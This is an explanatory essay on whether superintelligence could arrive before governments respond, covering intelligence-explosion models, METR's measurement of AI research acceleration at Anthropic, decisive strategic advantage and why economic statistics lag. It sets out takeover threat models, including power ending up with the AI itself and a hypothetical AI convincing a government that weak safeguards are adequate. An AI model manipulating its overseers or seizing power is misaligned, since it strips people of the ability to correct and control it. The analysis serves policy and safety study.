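# Whether superintelligence could arrive before institutions respond, and who would gain a decisive advantage

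## The question and the ideas it rests on

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it as of December 2026, though several of the world's most powerful companies are trying. Some researchers argue that one of them could succeed before governments respond effectively. Part of their reasoning is that officials judge AI mostly by growth, productivity and jobs, and superintelligence could arrive before those figures change. A separate argument is that whoever builds it first might gain so much power that nobody else could catch up. That power might end up with a company, a government, a small group of people or the AI itself.

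US Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh gave a clear example of the economic view on November 16, 2026, when he opened a conference on productivity and jobs with three scenarios, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the best one, AI raises productivity, the gains spread widely, and the economy grows persistently faster than its long-run average at close to full employment. In another, growth is still above average but automation raises unemployment. In the last, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, and the economy eventually recovers without the productivity gains. Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said that US productivity growth had been reasonably strong but "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside".

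Warsh did see that AI might change how research happens. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that he thought it could "supercharge idea generation", and that he then inferred what this would mean for growth. A central banker would be expected to focus on growth, so the speech is weak evidence about government as a whole. Other officials look at other issues. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the Director of National Intelligence, for instance, leads a federal task force on AI.

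Economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity and growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who projects that AI will add 0.71% to US productivity over ten years, with Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, whose scenarios reach growth of 18% a year, enough to double an economy in a little over four years. Little change in productivity figures in 2026 is consistent with Acemoglu's projection, but also with a large effect that has yet to appear.

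The change is easier to see inside the AI companies. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In June 2026, five months before Warsh's remark about productivity, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely write a coherent line of code only four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading AI firms. He expects that another year or two of the same trend would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", though he has a commercial interest in that forecast. The political debate has also intensified. At the start of December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

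### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

A superintelligence would outperform nearly every expert in that expert's own field, including the chess champion and the best contract lawyer. A chess program that beats every human player but cannot draft a contract is not a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the word in almost the same way, for AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

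American government documents from late 2026 use the term differently. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that makes "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for AI in general. The order borrows an existing legal definition of AI. As Giella quotes it, that definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. This includes an online shop's recommendation engine. The order is why Warsh says "SI" when he means AI. Sanders must have the older sense in mind, since a ban on everything the order's definition covers would include spam filters.

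An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does AI research and each gain in capability speeds up the next. The idea comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage in which Good says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

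Good's argument that AI improving AI would lead to an intelligence explosion shows that capability would rise, but not how fast. Suppose a laboratory's AI needs six months to design a successor that is twice as capable, the successor needs three months to double capability again, the next needs six weeks, and the intervals keep halving. They never add up to more than twelve months, so within a year capability would reach some physical limit. Now suppose that each doubling is so much harder than the last that the intervals run six months, nine months, then thirteen and a half. AI is still improving AI, as Good described, but progress is slowing down and there is no explosion. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty of the next improvement grows faster than the ability of the system looking for it.

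Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects predictions about AI, lists this forecast as a failure. The failed forecast doesn't affect the logic of his argument, but it suggests that the logic is a poor guide to timing.

### The point of no return and an adequate response

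A late response matters only if there is some moment after which it no longer helps. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls this the point of no return, the time after which people have lost most of their ability to change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. His *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argues that this is the date to plan around, and that it may fall years before any AI controls anything. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems, none of them superintelligent, spread through the economy and make a great deal of money. By the time people want to slow down, too many powerful interests oppose it. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose influence gradually over several years, which would make the point hard to date even in hindsight.

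He also made the link to economic figures. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that the point of no return could come years before AI speeds up growth in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. He called his arguments inconclusive.

An adequate response consists of rules, powers or agreements in force that can slow, stop or steer frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models. A law already in force that lets a regulator halt a training run would count, but a bill proposing the same power would not, and neither does Sanders's call for a ban. This standard is low in one respect, because a government could meet it and still use its power badly.

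Institutions can respond quickly without responding adequately. Giella found that federal officials were mostly complying with the renaming order about ten weeks after Trump signed it, but the order does not affect what companies build. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate accord around the same time. Such an accord is an adequate response only if it commits the signatories to changing their work and someone can hold them to it.

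Other cases are harder to sort. Amodei writes that Anthropic and other safety advocates have pushed for transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on labor, partly because nothing more seemed possible. He adds that these "are not enough". A transparency law can show officials what a company is building without giving them any means to stop it. Export controls can slow developers abroad but don't restrain a domestic leader, so whether they count depends on whose development is the concern.

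### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The second argument rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority great enough for its holder to dominate all rivals and stop them from catching up. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (Pimpale) traces the exact phrase to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A decisive strategic advantage is far more than a first-mover advantage, which is any gain from getting there first, whether or not it lasts. A company that releases the best chatbot and earns more than its competitors for six months has a first-mover advantage. A state whose AI could disable every rival's weapons and datacenters, and keep them disabled, would have a decisive strategic advantage.

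Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. For AI, the gap in capability between rivals therefore matters more than the level either one reaches. If two rivals had equally capable superintelligences, neither would have a decisive advantage over the other.

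Pimpale's historical comparison is the early Cold War, when, by his account, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war. Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill, and the opportunity shrank as the Soviet Union built bombers and then intercontinental missiles. Bostrom separates having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it, so on his terms the United States may have had one in those years. It did not have one on Pimpale's terms, which require both the ability and the "plausible political will" to halt everyone else's progress toward stronger technology while continuing one's own.

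Pimpale's version is better for predicting what a particular government would do. He accepts its odd implication that the same weapon can be decisive for a terrorist group and useless to a democracy. For the question of how much power the first developer would gain, ability has to come first, because the capability remains even if the person in charge changes.

A decisive advantage might lead to a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually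 form a singleton of some kind.

Bostrom describes one route to a singleton that involves AI, in which an agency gains a decisive lead from a technological breakthrough and uses it to keep others from catching up. A singleton could also form by agreement, and an actor with a decisive advantage might choose not to create one. Bostrom's argument for a singleton is that it could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot. His argument against is that a bad one would be harder to correct. A badly run state today loses people to its neighbors, falls behind them, and may end up copying them or facing their intervention. A bad singleton would have no neighbors, and with good enough surveillance it might last indefinitely.

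### The steps of the argument

Three of the claims that make up the argument concern timing:

1. AI research speeds itself up. AI systems take over enough of the work of improving AI that progress accelerates.
2. Economic figures lag. Businesses take time to adopt even a very capable system. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap", which opens when AI becomes able to handle 90% of knowledge-work jobs and closes when it is actually handling half of all such jobs. The essay gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.
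3. Institutions take longer than the time left. Amodei's version is that Congress can need several years to act, and that in those years AI can go from "an amusing toy" to his country of geniuses.

The rest concern advantage:

4. A lead lasts long enough to use. The first developer has to stay ahead until it has done something with its lead, while rivals copy, steal or rediscover what it knows.
5. The lead converts into power. This could happen through an economic lead that feeds itself (a decisive economic advantage) or by military means. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors, and its rivals to the Aztecs.
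6. Someone holds that power. A company may build the system and then lose control of it to a government, to a few of its own staff or to the AI. Alexandr Wang, one of Hendrycks's co-authors and now Meta's chief AI officer, has warned against a "handover" of society to AI.

The timing argument does not quite need all three of its steps, so multiplying their probabilities would understate the chance that superintelligence comes before institutions respond. If each step had a 70% chance, the product would be about 34%. But Amodei's forecast requires no intelligence explosion, only a little more of the existing trend by which models improve as companies add computing power. And a legislature could act too late even with perfectly timely statistics. The claims about advantage depend on one another more strictly, because a lead that disappears within a week can be converted into very little power,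 and without that power there is nothing for anyone to hold.

Either argument can be right while the other is wrong. If five companies in two countries reached superintelligence within weeks of each other, before any government had a relevant law in force, institutions would have failed to respond in time, but nobody would have a decisive advantage. Power could also become concentrated even if institutions responded early. Governments might act years ahead and pool their work in one international project, with strong punishments for any country that defects. Pimpale discusses such a treaty, a "CERN for AI", and concludes that it would give a decisive strategic advantage to the joint leadership of the countries running the project.

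The two arguments have one factor in common, the speed of AI progress. If AI went from human level to strongly superintelligent in hours or weeks, legislators would have no time to respond, and the first developer might hold technologies that its rivals were decades from reaching. Pimpale thinks systems built like today's language models would take months to years, so several projects could be advancing at once with none far ahead. Feedback loops other than AI improving its own algorithms are slower still. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says they may take five to 20 years to transform the world. In that time a legislature could pass a law, see it fail and pass another, and competitors would have years to catch up.

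## How AI research could speed itself up, and what has been measured

How fast AI progresses depends partly on whether AI can speed up its own development. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what AI companies choose to tell them. But in November 2026, a nonprofit that had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

### The feedback loop

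AI systems could speed up AI research by doing ordinary research work. A system writes code, runs an experiment on a new training method and works out which version did best. Some of these experiments lead to a better algorithm or cleaner training data, which lets the company train a stronger model on the same chips or run more copies of an equally good one. The company then gives the new model the next round of research. Because the new model works faster or better, the next improvement may take less time to find.

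In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on software because this loop is quick. A company can put a better model to work almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They expect a large effect because existing chips could run so many AI workers. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate their own research.

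AI already does some of the work of AI research and development. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only at a high level. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

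### When the loop accelerates

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, r. This measures how much software efficiency (the amount of AI work a company gets from a given set of chips) improves when the total research effort ever put into AI software doubles. If efficiency also doubles, r is 1. If it more than doubles, r is above 1 and progress accelerates. If it less than doubles, r is below 1 and progress fades.

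Two hypothetical cases show why the threshold is 1. In both, a company has fully automated its research and never buys another chip. Past research adds up to 100 units of effort, and the company's AI researchers supply another 100 units a year, so the total doubles in the first year. The company installs the improved software at that point and each time the total doubles again.

| Doubling of total effort | Effort needed | AI effort per year if r = 1.5 | Time taken if r = 1.5 | AI effort per year if r = 0.7 | Time taken if r = 0.7 |
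|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 12 months | 100 | 12 months |
| Second | 200 | 283 | 8.5 months | 162 | 14.8 months |
| Third | 400 | 800 | 6 months | 264 | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 800 | 2,263 | 4.2 months | 429 | 22.4 months |

Each round of research takes twice as much work as the last. When r is 1.5, each doubling of effort makes the AI workforce about 2.8 times as productive, so it finishes the next round sooner. When r is 0.7, the workforce becomes only about 1.6 times as productive, so each round takes longer.

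Economists express the same idea as an equation. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from a standard model of how ideas accumulate, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is software efficiency, L is research labor and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β is positive, and it allows for ideas getting harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labor equals computing power C multiplied by efficiency A. Substituting C × A for L gives:

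dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With computing power fixed, growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines r as λ divided by β, so r passes 1 at exactly this point. (The table assumes that λ is 1. Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same place but otherwise takes different values.)

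The best available estimates of r are above 1. Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. An earlier study of software research, by Erdil and colleagues, had less clear results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concludes from it only that returns might be high enough. All these estimates come from years when people did nearly all the research, so applying them to full automation is a large extrapolation.

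The equation also assumes that AI can use each improvement as soon as it appears. Ord points out that a real loop has a "generation time", the time one cycle takes. Capability can grow toward infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the case above where r is 1.5, the sixth doubling would take about two months, less than one such run. But by then the same chips would be doing about 180 times as much research as at the start. Even if a minimum generation time limits how often improvements arrive, each one can be larger than the last.

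Ord adds that the model describes efficiency, so it can include more AI workers but not smarter ones. Real AI companies can pursue both, so the model is something of a lower bound.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on AI research speeding itself up comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, as the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

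Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

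The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score per model. The index estimates each test's difficulty and places every model on the same scale, so models that took different tests can be compared. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To detect acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and compare their slopes. METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

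The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments. The industry's fastest rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's progress did not speed up that year, but it did by a similar amount in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models, only later. If so, the speedup was a one-time gain from a new training method and gives little reason to expect another.

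METR's account partly supports this. METR judged that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast.

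Readers cannot check that 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's own announcement, because outsiders saw the data. But the published scores show only that the pace rose, and the public has to trust METR's judgment that AI caused most of the rise.

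### Why researchers must speed up by more than the models do

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate of the speedup was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's unreleased models. Each researcher must have been getting more than 1.7 times as much done, because labor is only one of the things that research needs.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and AI assistants don't supply them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The formula calculates the speedup in research by multiplying the speedup in labor, raised to the power 0.55, by the growth in compute, raised to the power 0.45. By this formula, if compute stays the same, researchers must work about 2.6 times as fast for research to go 1.7 times as fast, and about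 3.5 times as fast for it to go twice as fast.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also accounts for training compute, the computing power used to train a model. A model's capability depends on both training compute and software, and AI research mainly speeds up the software. Suppose each used to supply half of all progress. For total progress to be 1.7 times as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally in finding those improvements, labor has to speed up by the square of 2.4, or nearly six times. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would require labor to speed up by four to nine times. She thinks the figure might now be about ten, because months of faster progress have already used up more of the easy discoveries.

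Ten is a lot. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Direct evidence of worker productivity mostly points to something smaller:

- Kwa starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the standard model gives a speedup of √8, or about 2.8. Longer-winded or barely useful code would lower it, and help with other tasks would raise it.
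- In a survey by METR (2026), people reported working three times as fast with AI, at the median, but said that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times.
- Some Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as twelve times in informal polls in October 2026. METR gave these little weight, EconoTimes reports, because people had answered without much thought.

Self-reports deserve caution. Kwa recalls an earlier METR experiment in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a true fourfold speedup from Anthropic's AI at the time "very unlikely". The gap between about three and about ten could mean that researchers sped up a great deal after the spring, that Cotra's model overestimates the speedup required, or, as nostalgebraist suspects,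 that some of the rise in test scores came from something other than faster researchers.

### Anthropic's threshold and Cotra's extrapolation

Anthropic has its own definition of "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. As Cotra summarizes it, the company crosses the threshold when overall capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this standard.

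Cotra argues that it already has. METR estimates the pace at about two and thinks AI explains most of the increase, so both conditions appear to hold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Other evidence suggests that Anthropic was close to the threshold months earlier. In a public risk report in August 2026, the company acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considers it plausible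 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra's conclusion is reasonable but not certain. The interval for the test scores runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could easily be below two. The choice of baseline also matters, because the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained earlier rate, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been unusually slow. The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 determines whether a company has met its own definition, but it has very little effect on the feedback loop.

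Cotra's larger claim is that if faster researchers build better AI, and better AI speeds up the researchers again, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and it holds only if the speedup compounds, which the published scores do not establish. Two straight lines with different slopes show that the pace changed once. In an intelligence explosion the slope would keep getting steeper, and detecting that would take scores from several more models.

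The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If this reading is right, AI may well be speeding up research, but by less than the headline figure.

Cotra also reasons that AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old pace, because Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate while faster progress makes new ideas scarce sooner. But experienced forecasters have already underestimated the speedup. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

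### What could slow the loop

**Experiments need chips.** A company running millions of AI researchers might have no computing power left to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Experiments might have to grow that way if methods that work in small models often fail in large ones. The counterargument is that researchers can already predict some large results from very small experiments, and AI may find better ways to do so, but nobody has the data to settle the question.

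Kwa replies that the supply of chips is growing too. Compute is tripling every year, which by his formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year even if researchers get no faster. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as fast, research would go about five times as fast. This answers the worry about the next few years, but it no longer supports an explosion through software alone, because progress would then depend on how quickly companies can build datacenters. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details.

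**AI has weak research judgment.** Research requires choosing worthwhile questions as well as writing the code to answer them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, 2026, reports new tests. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The assessment of Anthropic also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

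There are other signs that AI has some research judgment. Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. Even if AI's judgment is weak, that need not stop the loop while people can still supply their own. Kwa supports this with figures on code. Suppose researchers once spent half their time coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of human thought. If coding then took no time, researchers could at most double their thinking time, so the amount of code could at most double. Anthropic's rose eightfold, which is hard to reconcile with judgment being a complete bottleneck. The argument is weaker if much of the extra code is of little use, which Kwa considers plausible.

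**Many tasks have no answer that a computer can check.** AI has improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where a program can mark each attempt right or wrong and the model can learn from the result. In METR's original measurements, the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America, the main uncertainty is how far this kind of progress carries over to work where success is hard to define or slow to appear.

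In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is easy to check. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text that wasn't in its training data, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replied that the hard part is finding measures that a model can't game. Patel answers that real advances show up on many measures at once. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from work on translation and then proved good at generating text and images.

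Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. The data improved mostly through filtering and synthetic data generation, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields. Patel uses this finding to answer the worry that progress depends on data from human experts.

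This makes a good case that AI could become excellent at AI research, but a weaker one for superintelligence, which means being better than people at virtually everything. Chan and colleagues note that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the real world. AI might therefore speed up its own development well before it outperforms the best people in those fields.

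**Returns could fall.** In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Millions of copies of one AI system might also pursue the same few ideas. The main reply is that the estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 already allow for ideas getting harder to find. But a company's r could start above 1 and later fall below it.

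A temporary explosion could still change a great deal. In the example where r is 1.5, the first three doublings of effort take a little over two years and make the same chips about 23 times as productive. If r then fell below 1, progress would start to slow, but the company would keep its much larger AI workforce.

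## Why economic statistics may give little warning

If AI research speeds itself up, the acceleration will begin inside a handful of companies, and economic growth, productivity and employment may not change at that point.

The Spectator's *What happens when AI surpasses humans?*, an August 2025 essay by the head of an AI company, describes a dinner with economists. Another AI executive told them that their GDP analysis did not measure what he cared about, because AI was "more like a geopolitical question". The essay gives the example of a superintelligent alien landing in Washington. Most people would want to know whether they were safe and who was now in charge before they estimated the effect on GDP per head.

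Kokotajlo thinks GDP is an unreliable warning sign for officials, because AI could become powerful enough to threaten a country before it transforms that country's economy.

### Two effects with separate delays

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo doubts that fusion power, space mining or 3D printing will speed up the world economy in the next twenty years or so. If growth in gross world product does jump, the likely reason is that AI has gained new abilities, so the jump must come some time after AI gains them. He compares forecasting AI from economic growth to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

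AI's abilities would also bring about the point of no return, though perhaps not the same abilities that speed up growth. This too would take time, because someone (or some AI system) would have to use those abilities before people lost their influence. There are therefore four unknowns: when AI can do what faster growth requires, how long output then takes to respond, when AI can do what a point of no return requires, and how long the point of no return then takes to arrive.

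Suppose AI acquires both the abilities useful to business and the dangerous ones in 2028. If businesses need four years to put AI to use and a political faction needs one, the point of no return comes in 2029 and economic growth follows in 2032. Now suppose the abilities useful to business arrive in 2027 and raise output within a year, while the dangerous ones arrive only in 2031. Growth then gives at least three years' warning.

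Kokotajlo does not claim to know which case is closer to the truth, and he allows that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. He argues that anyone who expects the two to happen at about the same time has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

One objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that the world economy won't accelerate until AI takes over an unusually large share of the tasks people do, perhaps 30%, and that by then it may well be able to do at least one of the things that lead to a point of no return. The 30% figure is a guess. If automating 5% of tasks were enough to raise growth visibly, the objection would be much stronger.

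### How growth could come second

New abilities tend to appear first in AI systems that are expensive to run. An AI can speed up the economy only if it does ordinary jobs for less than people charge, but Kokotajlo suggests that a single system might be enough to be the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day. In one of his scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is too expensive for work such as drafting contracts, but it is clever enough to convince the government that weak safeguards are adequate.

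This route looks less likely now than when he described it in 2020. If one developer could run millions of expert-level AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues calculate, ordinary employers could afford such AI almost from the start.

States could also keep the technology to themselves. In something like a cold war between superpowers, most of the world's best AI research might not be for sale, and so would not produce the economic growth it could have. A company can do this on a small scale by reserving its best model for its own researchers. Anthropic had unreleased models when METR measured its progress, though withholding a model temporarily is much less extreme than never selling it.

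Research could also advance faster than businesses adopt its results. By the time businesses have adopted a system widely enough to lift growth above 3% a year, its developers may have built several better ones, and one of those may be dangerous almost as soon as it exists. In the earlier example in which r is 1.5, the first four doublings of research effort take about two and a half years and make the same chips 64 times as productive. If a business took that long to reorganize around the original system, the developer would be four rounds of improvement ahead by the time the business started to see gains. This could happen without high prices or secrecy, and it fits 2026 best because progress at Anthropic sped up while productivity growth across the US economy did not.

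### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the world's oceans. The Industrial Revolution conventionally begins around 1760, and on his reading world growth only really picked up around 1850. The rest of the world had therefore passed something like a point of no return long before output took off. Conquest can also be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

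The precedent is weaker than it appears. A critic argued in the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth was already unusual by 1700. He used population as a stand-in for output, which is reasonable for centuries when income per person changed little.

| Period | Annual population growth, UK | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
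| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast for the time. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, whereas standard estimates are nearer 50-fold. Britain's growth had almost tripled by the period that ended in 1700. But Spain's had hardly changed, even though Spain had conquered far more of the Americas, so the Spanish figures support Kokotajlo better than the British ones do.

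Kokotajlo replied with estimates that world output grew by about 0.27% a year in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, 0.12% in the first half of the seventeenth and 0.40% in the second half. An observer would therefore have first suspected a new trend around 1700, after most of the conquests Kokotajlo had in mind. In his critic's modern equivalent, US output would double in 15 years and then again in seven, and everyone would agree that something had changed only at the end of the seven. Kokotajlo conceded that the history supported him less than he had thought, and that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than gross world product.

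So anyone with good national data could have seen the signs, but until about 1700 they could easily have attributed them to noise or to recovery from earlier disasters. Modern statisticians have far better data but might have far less time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the arrival of advanced AI as like the Industrial Revolution "but 10x-100x faster". At a hundred times the speed, the changes that took place between 1500 and 1700 would take two years.

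### How little research adds to GDP

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that AI systems at the leading US companies do research worth $50 billion a year. That is 0.17% of US GDP, which is about $30 trillion. If the AI then does twice as much research, and statisticians count all of it at the old price, GDP rises by another $50 billion. Over a year, that would raise growth from 2.2% to just under 2.4%.

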